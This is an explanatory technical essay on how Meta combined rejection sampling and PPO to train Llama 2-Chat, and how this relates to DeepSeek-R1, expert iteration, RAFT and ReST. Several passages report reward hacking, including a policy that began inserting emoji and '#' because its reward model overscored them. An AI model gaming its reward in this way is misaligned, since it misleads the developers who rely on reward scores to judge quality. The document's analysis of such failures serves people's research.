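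Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss a slow decline. Suppose three successive versions each win 46% of poetry comparisons against their predecessor, which is close enough to 50% to ignore. If the odds multiply from version to version, as the loss for Meta's reward models implies, the last version would win only 38% against the original. A developer can detect the decline by comparing every new version with the same early one, much as AlphaStar kept its old agents as opponents.

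Meta did reuse old tests for safety. It recorded prompts that had produced unsafe answers in earlier attacks by its testers and tried them on each new candidate. On average, candidates handled 90% of them safely. For skills such as poetry, a similar collection would contain prompts that earlier versions had answered well, but Touvron and colleagues don't describe one. Rhyme would suit such a test, because a program can check it by looking up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary.

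Meta also compared scores prompt by prompt when it tested the effect of safety training. It plotted the scores of a checkpoint trained without adversarial prompts against those of one trained with them, and found no group of helpfulness prompts whose scores had dropped. A plot like this can reveal a loss that affects only a few prompts, which an average cannot. It would reveal a loss of rhyming ability only if the reward model gave lower scores to poems that failed to rhyme.

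When developers do not know which skills are at risk, they can measure the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model on the training prompts. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, a larger divergence predicted more forgetting, and measuring it required no data from older tasks. The divergence does not identify which skill declined, so developers still have to test for particular losses.

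When a test shows that a model has lost a skill, sampling many answers to the same prompt helps the developer choose a remedy. If at least a few of 32 samples for a rhymed poem rhyme well, rejection sampling can make good rhymes common again, provided the reward model scores them higher than the other samples. If none rhyme well, there are no good samples to select, and the developer needs answers from earlier models, as Meta used, or new ones written by people.

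## Adding PPO after rejection sampling

After RLHF-V4, Meta added PPO to rejection sampling, which it had previously used alone. It fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, then ran PPO on the resulting checkpoint before sampling again. The policy had already been through several rounds of selection, so PPO started from a fairly strong chat model.

### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues write that rejection sampling and PPO differ mainly in breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of answers sampled per prompt, which is K in rejection sampling and one in PPO. PPO has more depth because it samples each new batch from the latest policy, while rejection sampling uses a fixed one.

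Breadth helps when good answers are rare. If a policy writes a good answer one time in ten, ten draws will include at least one 65% of the time, compared with 10% for PPO's single draw. Depth helps when one improvement makes another possible. For example, a policy might learn early in a PPO run to explain things in steps. Its later answers will then differ in how well they do so, and PPO can reinforce the better ones. With rejection sampling, this second improvement can't happen until the next round.

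Touvron and colleagues add that repeated rounds of rejection sampling reduce the difference, because each round samples from the policy the previous round improved. The difference was still large, because the policy supplying the answers changed about five times over five versions, but 200 to 400 times in a single PPO run.

### The objective

PPO training searches for the policy π that maximises the average of R(g | p), where the prompts p come from Meta's dataset and π writes the answers g. The reward for an answer is

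R(g | p) = R̃_c(g | p) − β · D_KL(π_θ(g | p) ‖ π₀(g | p)).

R̃_c combines the scores of the two reward models, π_θ is the policy in training, D_KL is the KL divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" describes π₀, the reference policy for PPO's KL penalty, only as the original policy. It was most likely the rejection-sampling checkpoint, since PPO started from that checkpoint. If so, the penalty did not apply to the changes rejection sampling had already made to the model.

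### One reward from two reward models

Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. For each answer, with safety score R_s and helpfulness score R_h, the combined score R_c was

- R_s, if the prompt had a tag or R_s was below 0.15
- R_h, otherwise.

The last two columns below show this rule's results for four of Meta's published examples, first as if the prompt had no tag and then as if it had one.

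| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | R_c without a tag | R_c with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Refuses to help sell cars that do not run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Accepts the invitation for pizza, in character | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Declines the invitation for pizza | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The rule depended on tagging the right prompts. The Ponzi scheme explanation has a safety score above 0.15, so it would earn almost the maximum reward if its prompt were untagged. Tagging the pizza invitation would make declining it score higher than accepting it.

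The threshold was a backstop for unsafe answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, so a threshold this low rarely overrides the helpfulness score by mistake. But it misses many unsafe answers, since only 55% of them fell below it. The reward can also drop abruptly at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.98 gets a reward of 0.98 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

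Meta then applied the logit function, log(s/(1 − s)), to R_c. This undoes the squeezing of scores into the range from 0 to 1, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 becomes 0.70, while the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 becomes only 0.04. Next, Meta whitened the results, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. They do not specify which answers they used to calculate the average.

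"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" also does not state whether rejection sampling used the same rule as PPO. The logit and whitening steps would not have affected which answer was selected, because they preserve the order of the answers, but the choice between safety and helpfulness scores would have mattered. Under this rule, best-of-K would pick the safest answer to a tagged prompt and, in most cases, the most helpful answer above the threshold to an untagged one.

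### The settings

Meta used these PPO settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 512 |
| Mini-batch size | 64, with one gradient step each |
| Clip threshold | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, constant |
| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| β, 7B and 13B models | 0.01 |
| β, 34B and 70B models | 0.005 |
| Iterations | 200 to 400 |

Each iteration therefore took eight gradient steps on 512 answers. By the eighth step, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the answers, and the clip threshold limits the effect of this mismatch. PPO divides the current probability of the sampled text by its probability at the time of sampling. A better-than-expected answer stops raising the probability once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a worse-than-expected answer stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

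A full run used about 100,000 to 200,000 answers and 1,600 to 3,200 gradient steps. The learning rate was a twentieth of the initial rate for SFT. Meta scored the policy on held-out prompts to decide when to stop early.

The KL penalty was light. If whitening gave the rewards a standard deviation of 1, then with a β of 0.01 the KL divergence had to reach 100 for the penalty to cancel one standard deviation of reward. By comparison, selecting the best of 100 answers produces a KL divergence of at most 3.62 from the original distribution.

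The mathematics of the objective leads to the same conclusion. In the policy that maximises it, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under π₀ multiplied by exp(R̃_c/β). Liu and colleagues used a target of this form for statistical rejection sampling. At a β of 0.01, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was under π₀. A policy at this optimum would write little except its highest-scoring answers. Short training and early stopping probably did more than the KL penalty to keep Llama 2-Chat from reaching it, though Meta did not publish the KL divergence of its PPO runs.

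### What PPO added to V5

Touvron and colleagues chart V5's win rates against ChatGPT with and without PPO. Raschka, in Ahead of AI's *LLM Training*, concludes from the chart that the version with PPO was better. Lambert, writing when Meta released the models, called the improvement "a small nudge" and saw a slight advantage for PPO in some evaluations. Touvron and colleagues do not discuss the difference in their text.

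Meta used its own reward models and GPT-4 as judges. PPO trains the policy to raise the scores of reward models like these, so a higher win rate on their scores is evidence that the optimisation worked, but weak evidence that people would prefer the answers. GPT-4 is more neutral, but the win rates still have standard errors of about 2 points for helpfulness and 1.3 for safety, so a small improvement could be partly due to chance.

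Meta's human evaluation compared the finished models with those of other developers, so it does not isolate the effect of adding PPO. The paper also gives an example of a safer answer, in which an early SFT model wrote a scam email on request and V5 with PPO refused. All the rounds in between could have contributed to that change, so the example does not isolate PPO's effect either.

Meta did not report a run of PPO without the earlier rejection-sampling rounds, a comparison Raschka said he would like to see. It also did not compare PPO with an additional round of rejection sampling from the same checkpoint. The V5 results suggest that PPO slightly improved a model that had already gone through rejection sampling. Without those comparisons, it is unclear whether PPO alone would have done as well, or whether more rejection sampling would have brought the same gain. For Llama 3, Meta replaced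 PPO with another method.

PPO may have mattered more for the smaller models, which had learned from the 70B model's answers during rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The training settings show that Meta ran PPO on every size, and in PPO each model learns from its own answers. A 7B model that had learned to imitate confident statements without knowing the facts could then lose reward for its own mistakes, if the reward model detected them. Meta did not report PPO's effect at each size, so this is a guess.

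### The case for fine-tuning first

PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy writes, so it should work better when the policy already writes good answers fairly often. A strong starting checkpoint also needs less change, which helps because PPO updates the policy in small steps and the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like those that annotators compared.

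*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning hardly converged when it began from a pretrained model. The model followed instructions so poorly that its answers received very low scores, which made the updates unstable. Starting from a pretrained model or an early SFT checkpoint also led to reward hacking. These results support doing SFT before reinforcement learning, but they do not show that Meta, which had a finished SFT model before RLHF-V1, also needed four versions of rejection sampling.

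A closer test comes from WebSailor, a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), its developers compared reinforcement learning alone with rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and the second version performed much better by the end of training. The survey attributes the need for fine-tuning to sparse rewards, since an untrained system rarely completes such a long task and so has few successes to learn from. Only about half of the papers in the survey fine-tune first, and how long that stage should last is still an open question.

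This problem was less severe for Llama 2-Chat. Meta's reward models scored every answer, so PPO could learn from the difference between two poor answers. Rejection sampling probably gave PPO a better start, but the benefit should have been smaller than in WebSailor.

Rejection sampling also cannot help with prompts for which the policy never writes a good answer. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 32 solutions per problem from a four-billion-parameter model on a large set of mathematics problems. The model found a correct solution to fewer than half of them. When every attempt fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, and rejection sampling has no correct solution to select.

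### The case against: less variety to explore

Fine-tuning can also make reinforcement learning harder by leaving the policy with fewer different answers to try. Researchers usually measure this variety with entropy, which is low when the policy concentrates probability on a few possible next tokens. PPO learns by comparing the rewards for different answers, so it has little to compare when entropy is very low.

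*Light-IF* (2025) found that SFT lowered entropy even on examples outside the training set and that this harmed the reinforcement learning that followed. *E3-TIR* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, similarly found that models with SFT before reinforcement learning started strongly, then stagnated or collapsed as their entropy fell sharply. Late in training, the SFT models' reasoning also formed far fewer distinct groups when sorted by similarity.

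The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), reinforcement learning added less as the number of passes over the fine-tuning data increased. The smaller gain alone is not an argument against fine-tuning, because a model that starts at a higher level has less room to improve. More direct evidence of harm comes from runs in the same paper where an SFT loss dominated throughout reinforcement learning. In those runs, entropy collapsed and the policy became stuck in the patterns of the example solutions.

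Qu and colleagues found problems with both long and short fine-tuning on human-written solutions. After several passes, the model had memorised the solutions and its entropy was too low for it to explore. When they stopped early, entropy was high, but the model could not reliably write in either its original style or that of the solutions. These results apply only partly to Meta, because its chosen answers came from a chat model, and a similar model could probably learn them more easily without such disruption.

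Lost variety is also hard to restore during reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for high entropy, but the policy's choices became increasingly random and it solved no more of the hard problems. Their method instead gives the model the opening of a human-written solution during training and has it continue from there, without training on the human text itself. On a set of hard training problems, a model trained this way solved 10% more than one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

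Some evidence that variety matters for the final result comes from gentler forms of fine-tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT can move the policy. Models trained this way improved more slowly at the start of reinforcement learning than those with ordinary SFT, but kept higher entropy and eventually overtook them. *Light-IF* also preserves entropy, by training on only a selected share of the tokens at each step.

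A developer can also preserve variety when choosing the data. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) samples several answers to each prompt at a high temperature and mainly keeps prompts that the model answers correctly only some of the time. It drops prompts the model always gets wrong and limits the share of prompts the model always gets right. Meta kept one answer to every prompt, even when all K answers were nearly identical. Training on those prompts can only raise the probability of answers the policy already gives.

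*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) argues that different ways of solving the same problem also shape what a model can explore later. Meta kept only one answer per prompt within each round, although the older answers it added after V3 may have restored some alternatives. The same paper cites earlier work showing that high accuracy after SFT does not guarantee high accuracy after reinforcement learning. Meta used reward-model scores to choose among candidate models in each round, but the highest-scoring candidate after rejection sampling was likewise not necessarily the best starting point for PPO.

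Most of these experiments used mathematics, tools or other tasks with checkable answers, so they may overstate the problem for conversation. Llama 2-Chat's responses had also lost variety mainly on factual prompts. PPO therefore probably had enough variety to learn from on a request for a poem, but it had much less on a question about a capital city. If the policy always gave the same wrong answer to such a question, PPO would have had difficulty correcting it.

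### DeepSeek-R1 and the reverse order

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its developers placed rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of examples of long reasoning. The result was Dev1.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, mainly using rules that checked whether answers were correct. The result was Dev2.
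3. They sampled answers from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, kept correct ones and used them for SFT. The result was Dev3.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, adding reward models for helpfulness and safety. The result was DeepSeek-R1.

The third stage used about 600,000 selected reasoning examples and 200,000 others, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this stage restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than continuing from Dev2. Meta probably also restarted from its pretrained model.

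DeepSeek began with reinforcement learning and Meta with rejection sampling, but the two orders are fairly similar because both developers alternated between the methods. Meta's PPO-trained policy could supply the answers for the next selection, just as Dev2 did for Dev3. GRPO also combines the breadth of Meta's rejection sampling with the depth of its PPO, because DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question from a policy that it kept updating.

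DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, along with R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. In the table below, AIME is a mathematics competition, Codeforces hosts programming contests, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | Last stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
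|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Rejection sampling and SFT | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Dev3 did at least as well as Dev2 on all five tests, even though it inherited none of Dev2's parameters. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on selected answers can therefore transfer much of what another model learned through reinforcement learning. The transfer was incomplete, since the score on C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, fell from 91.9 to 86.4 before recovering to 91.8 after the second stage of reinforcement learning.

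R1-Zero's results give some support to the argument that fine-tuning restricts exploration. It scored higher than the finished DeepSeek-R1 on a Chinese mathematics competition (88.1 to 78.8) and on graduate-level science questions (75.8 to 71.5). But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, and it did badly on general requests. For a chat model like Llama 2-Chat, those weaknesses would outweigh the higher scores.

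The last stage is the closest parallel to Meta's use of PPO, since it applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint from rejection sampling. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the ArenaHard score by 16.7. Some of this gain may reflect the choice of test. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgements that another of its models had made using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward resembled that benchmark.

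Another likely reason for the larger gain is that Dev3 had never trained against a preference-based reward, whereas Llama 2-Chat had already gone through several rounds of selection by preference-based reward models, which left PPO less to improve. In this last stage, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text, and used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

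## How the method relates to expert iteration, RAFT and ReST

Meta's rejection-sampling rounds follow a pattern older than chat models. A developer uses extra computation to get better outputs than a model normally produces, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process with the improved model. In Llama 2-Chat, the extra computation went into generating K answers to each prompt and scoring them. Related methods use a different kind of search, keep more than one answer per prompt, or restart from a different checkpoint. Several were published with experiments that Meta did not report for its own method.

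### Expert iteration in the game of Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this pattern expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a hexagonal grid with an unbroken chain of stones. Their "apprentice" is a neural network that chooses a move without looking ahead. Their "expert" is a slower program that searches through possible continuations with the network's help. One iteration has four steps:

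1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for a strong move in each position.
3. The researchers train a new network to reproduce the expert's choices.
4. The new network guides the search in the next iteration, which makes the expert stronger too.

The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and spends more simulations on promising moves. At each point, it tries the move with the highest value of

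r/n + c√(log N / n) + wπ/(n + 1).

Here N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is how many of them tried the move, r is their total reward, π is the probability the network gives the move, and c and w are constants. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves with few trials, and the third favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. The network's influence shrinks as a move is tried more often. With w at 100, as in the experiments, a move with a π of 0.3 gets a bonus of 15 from the third term after one trial and 0.3 after 99.

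A search guided by a trained network beat the plain search in 97% of games. The plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version. After full training, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. DeepMind independently developed a version of the same algorithm for its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

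In Llama 2-Chat, the policy corresponds to the apprentice in expert iteration, and best-of-K sampling corresponds to the expert. Anthony and colleagues identify two limits on progress in each iteration, how far the expert outperforms the apprentice and how much of that advantage the new apprentice learns. For Meta, these were the gap between the best and the typical sampled answer, and how much of that gap fine-tuning closed.

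Best-of-K is a weak expert compared with tree search. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with a simpler Monte Carlo search, which samples continuations from a fixed policy and adapts only the choice of the first move. This simpler search is the closest to best-of-K of those tested, although the comparison is an inference. Tree search was about 85 Elo points stronger on average across six networks, and the advantage compounded over training. An agent trained with the simpler search lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108, while an agent whose search adjusted its policy during the simulations won by 375 to 273.

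Tree search is hard to apply to chat because it has to visit the same positions repeatedly. A nine-by-nine Hex board offers at most 81 moves, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. The rules of Hex also determine who has won, so the final reward is never wrong. Meta's reward models could be wrong, so a stronger search against them could have found more answers that they scored too highly.

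The Hex experiments also compared two training targets for the apprentice. One network learned only the move the search chose, and another learned the share of simulations the search gave each move. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the first. The shares show when two moves are nearly equal. Best-of-K resembles the weaker option because it trains on the top answer and discards the scores.

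Anthony and colleagues restarted the imitation step from scratch in every iteration. In one version they trained on only the newest data, and in another they pooled data from earlier iterations. The pooled version did substantially better, partly because it needed fewer new moves per iteration and so could improve the expert more often. Meta's reuse of older samples after RLHF-V3 resembles the pooled version, though Meta did it to recover lost skills.

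### RAFT, ReST and ReST-EM step by step

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the closest published method to Meta's. It appeared in April 2023, three months before Llama 2. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proceed as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 2,048 prompts.
2. Have the current model write K answers to each prompt.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each.
4. Fine-tune the current model on these 2,048 answers for two passes, then repeat until the reward stops rising.

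RAFT uses the same selection rule as Meta, but its cycles are much smaller. Its main experiments took 10 to 18 iterations, with about 20,000 to 37,000 chosen answers per run. Meta's final dataset contained millions.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, separate the costly sampling from the cheaper training. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, works like this:

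1. **Grow:** the current policy writes many outputs for each input. A reward model scores them, and the researchers add them to the original human-written data.
2. **Improve:** the researchers fine-tune the policy on every example that scores above a threshold.
3. They raise the threshold and fine-tune the resulting policy again, with a lower learning rate, on a smaller and better subset.
4. After several Improve steps, the final policy writes the outputs for the next Grow step.

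The original data stays in the mixture to keep the policy from drifting too far, but it must also pass the threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step after each Grow step and a cut-off at a fixed quantile of the scores.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for problems with checkable answers. In their version, ReST-EM:

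1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem.
2. A program marks every solution right or wrong.
3. The researchers keep the right ones, up to ten per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate the data.
4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on this set, and the result writes the next solutions.

ReST-EM leaves out human-written solutions. Singh and colleagues also discuss Rejection Sampling Fine-tuning (RFT), a 2023 method by Yuan and colleagues that amounts to a single iteration of ReST-EM. Despite its name, RFT differs from Meta's method because it selects answers by correctness instead of taking the one a reward model scores highest.

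### One loss with different weights

All these methods for language models can use the same fine-tuning loss:

−Σ w(x, y) log π_θ(y | x).

The sum is over the sampled answers y to each prompt x. The weight w is 1 for answers the developer keeps and 0 for the rest. The methods differ mainly in how they set w.

This loss has a close connection to policy gradients, the branch of reinforcement learning that includes PPO. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average weight of the policy's answers, J = Σ π_θ(y | x) w(x, y), where the sum now covers all possible answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

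∇J = Σ π_θ(y | x) w(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x).

This is the average of w ∇log π_θ over answers drawn from the current policy. Fine-tuning on freshly sampled answers updates the model in the same direction. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on valid answers only gives an update in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. The two updates differ only in size, by a constant factor that depends on the share of valid answers.

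Fine-tuning on the kept answers matches REINFORCE exactly only for the first update, because the policy then moves away from π_old, the policy that generated them. After that, fine-tuning is equivalent to REINFORCE on the current policy π_θ with every reward multiplied by π_old(y | x)/π_θ(y | x). When training makes a kept answer more probable, this ratio falls and the answer counts for less. Training therefore settles when the model produces the kept answers in the same proportions as the fine-tuning data. A policy-gradient method that keeps sampling does not settle there and can go on concentrating probability on the highest-reward answers.

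In best-of-K, an answer outscores the other K − 1 samples with probability F^(K−1), where F is the share of the old policy's answers that score lower. On average, best-of-K therefore acts like a policy gradient with F^(K−1) as the reward. When K is 10, an answer that outscores 90% of the old policy's answers has an effective reward of 0.39, and a median answer has 0.002.

The four invented answers about the salty sea show how the weights differ. The last column uses a common policy-gradient rule that subtracts the average score from each answer's score.

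| Answer | Score | Best-of-4 | ReST, threshold 0.5 | ReST, threshold 0.7 | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good explanation | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| B, same with a long list | 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.14 |
| C, one bare sentence | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| D, salt comes from fish | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

Only the last column contains negative weights, which push the policy away from bad answers. Best-of-4 gives B and D the same weight, although B is a decent answer and D is false. In practice B probably fares better than D, because its wording overlaps with A's. With a threshold of 0.8, ReST would drop the prompt altogether.

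*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that leaving out negative examples loses little. It assumes that where a right and a wrong solution diverge, the push away from the wrong step equals the push towards the right one, so training on right solutions alone gives half the full update in the same direction. This is a strong assumption. With only two possible next tokens, the two pushes have the same direction but are equal in size only when both tokens are equally likely. With thousands of possible tokens, a push away from one wrong token spreads probability over all the others, including other wrong ones.

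### The same procedure as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for problems with unobserved variables. Let O be the event that an answer succeeds. The model's chance of success on prompt x is the sum, over all answers, of π_θ(y | x) times p(O | x, y), the chance that answer y succeeds. This sum covers far too many answers to calculate, so EM works with a lower bound. For any distribution q over answers,

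log p(O | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ π_θ),

where E_q is an average over answers drawn from q. Each iteration raises the bound in two steps:

- **E-step:** hold the policy fixed and choose the best q. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the policy by its chance of success, then rescales the results to sum to one.
- **M-step:** hold q fixed and choose the policy closest to it. This is fine-tuning on answers weighted by their chance of success.

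When answers are either right or wrong, the E-step removes the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. After the E-step, q gives the two right answers probabilities of 75% and 25%. ReST-EM approximates the E-step by sampling answers and filtering them.

The M-step specifies which distribution the model should match but not which checkpoint training should start from. The theory therefore allows both ReST, which continues from its latest policy, and ReST-EM, which restarts from the pretrained model. It guarantees that the bound never falls, but only on the training prompts and only if both steps are exact, and real fine-tuning is not exact.

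Best-of-K fits this account less well. Singh and colleagues interpret RAFT as EM on small batches, where selecting the top answer is the E-step. But the effective reward F^(K−1) measures how an answer compares with the previous policy's other answers, so success becomes harder as the policy improves, and the procedure never finishes maximising one fixed quantity. This inference agrees with the earlier calculation that repeated best-of-K keeps narrowing the distribution, while repeated filtering for correctness does not.

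### RAFT compared with PPO

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of Llama 2, on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They also trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons, which reached about 75% accuracy, and then ran RAFT and PPO from the same SFT checkpoint. The table gives results on 4,608 held-out prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the preferred answers, so lower is better.

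| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

With 32 sampled answers per prompt (K = 32), RAFT had a higher reward and lower perplexity than either PPO run. With K = 8, its perplexity was still lower but its reward was about the same as the better PPO run's, so its lead in reward depended on drawing more answers. Earlier in training, below a reward of about 1.85, PPO balanced reward and perplexity at least as well as RAFT, because RAFT changes the model sharply in its first iterations.

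Seven human experts and GPT-4 also judged answers to 100 prompts. The human judges did not know which model had written which answer.

| RAFT with K = 32 compared with | Human judges: win, lose, tie | GPT-4: win, lose, tie |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 66, 14, 20 | 65, 32, 3 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 44, 32, 24 | 69, 28, 3 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 40, 24, 36 | 48, 37, 15 |

Human judges clearly preferred RAFT to the first PPO run. Against the second run, RAFT won 58% of the 76 comparisons that had a winner, with a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could explain the result. RAFT's answers were 22% to 25% longer than PPO's. The extra detail may have been useful, but judges can also favour length for its own sake.

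On eight A40 GPUs, RAFT took 5 hours to converge with K = 8, 6.05 hours with K = 16 and 7.05 hours with K = 32. Runs with larger K needed fewer iterations, so a run with K = 32 generated about 2.7 times as many answers as one with K = 8 but took only 1.4 times as long. The fastest PPO run, which used a KL penalty of 0.01, took about 8.7 hours. Dong and colleagues do not list its final reward, so the PPO time and reward in this comparison come from different runs.

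The PPO baseline was also limited. Dong and colleagues trained the whole model with RAFT, but PPO ran out of memory when training all the parameters, so they used LoRA for it, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They tried a few values for PPO's KL penalty, learning rate and number of passes, but otherwise mostly kept the defaults of TRL, an open-source training library. The results show that RAFT can beat a modest PPO set-up on the same hardware, but they are weaker evidence about carefully tuned PPO that trains all the parameters, which a large company could afford.

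### How K, temperature and errors in the reward affected RAFT

Meta published no comparison of models trained with different values of K, the number of responses sampled per prompt, so RAFT's tests are useful evidence of its effect. At a temperature of 0.85, the final reward rose from 2.180 with K at 8 to 2.251 at 16 and 2.329 at 32. Perplexity was the same for all three. Each doubling added about 0.07 to 0.08, while training with K at 8 raised the reward by about 1.4 in total.

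Temperature had less effect on the reward but more on variety:

| Temperature, K = 8 | Best-of-8 reward before training | Final reward of the trained model | Variety of wording compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 | lower |
| 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 | mostly lower |
| 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 | higher |

The trained model's average reward stayed well below that of the first answers the researchers could select to train it, especially at a temperature of 0.7. In expert iteration terms, the apprentice learned only part of the expert's advantage. The best answers at 0.7 scored 0.93 higher than those at 1.0, but the resulting models differed by only 0.055. Meta plotted the scores of selected samples, and a higher score there can therefore overstate the benefit to the trained model.

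In Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiments, best-of-8 rewards fell as the sampling temperature rose, whereas Meta found an optimum of 1.2 to 1.3 for one RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat. Meta considered more samples per prompt and a model that had already gone through preference training, while Dong and colleagues used an SFT model that sometimes produced random symbols at high temperatures. The RAFT results still give a reason to sample at a fairly high temperature, since repeated selection reduced variety at 0.7 and increased it at 1.0.

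RAFT can also include a KL penalty, which lowers an answer's score if the current model assigns it a much higher probability than the initial model did. With K at 8, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029 and kept the model closer to the initial one, but hardly changed perplexity or variety. Best-of-K training was already stable enough without the penalty that adding it brought little benefit by these measures.

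Dong and colleagues added random errors to the reward to imitate mistakes that arise from combining several reward models. Meta combined reward models for helpfulness and safety. With the added errors, PPO converged more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT's results changed little. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect on best-of-K because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Random errors sometimes cause a worse answer to be selected, but the selected answers still score well above the current model's average.

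Consistent errors in the reward model are more dangerous. In one test, the researchers trained against a 124-million-parameter reward model and used the larger one to measure true quality. RAFT's quality peaked higher than PPO's but then fell significantly as training continued. In an earlier experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave high scores to emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon inserted them at random. The researchers noticed that the selected answers had become less varied and filtered out the affected ones.

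### Training a smaller model on a larger model's answers

Dong and colleagues suggested generating answers with a 70-billion-parameter model and training models of several sizes on them, as Meta did. They tested the idea with smaller models. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which had received no SFT, started with a reward of −1.23. RAFT on its own answers raised this to 0.210, while training on answers from LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.739. Training on LLaMA-7B's answers also made GPT-Neo's wording more varied, although its perplexity was slightly worse (6.625 against 6.468).

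Singh and colleagues found the same advantage on mathematics. A smaller version of Google's language model PaLM 2 improved more when they trained it on a larger version's correct solutions than on its own. The larger model had solved more of the training problems, which probably explains the difference.

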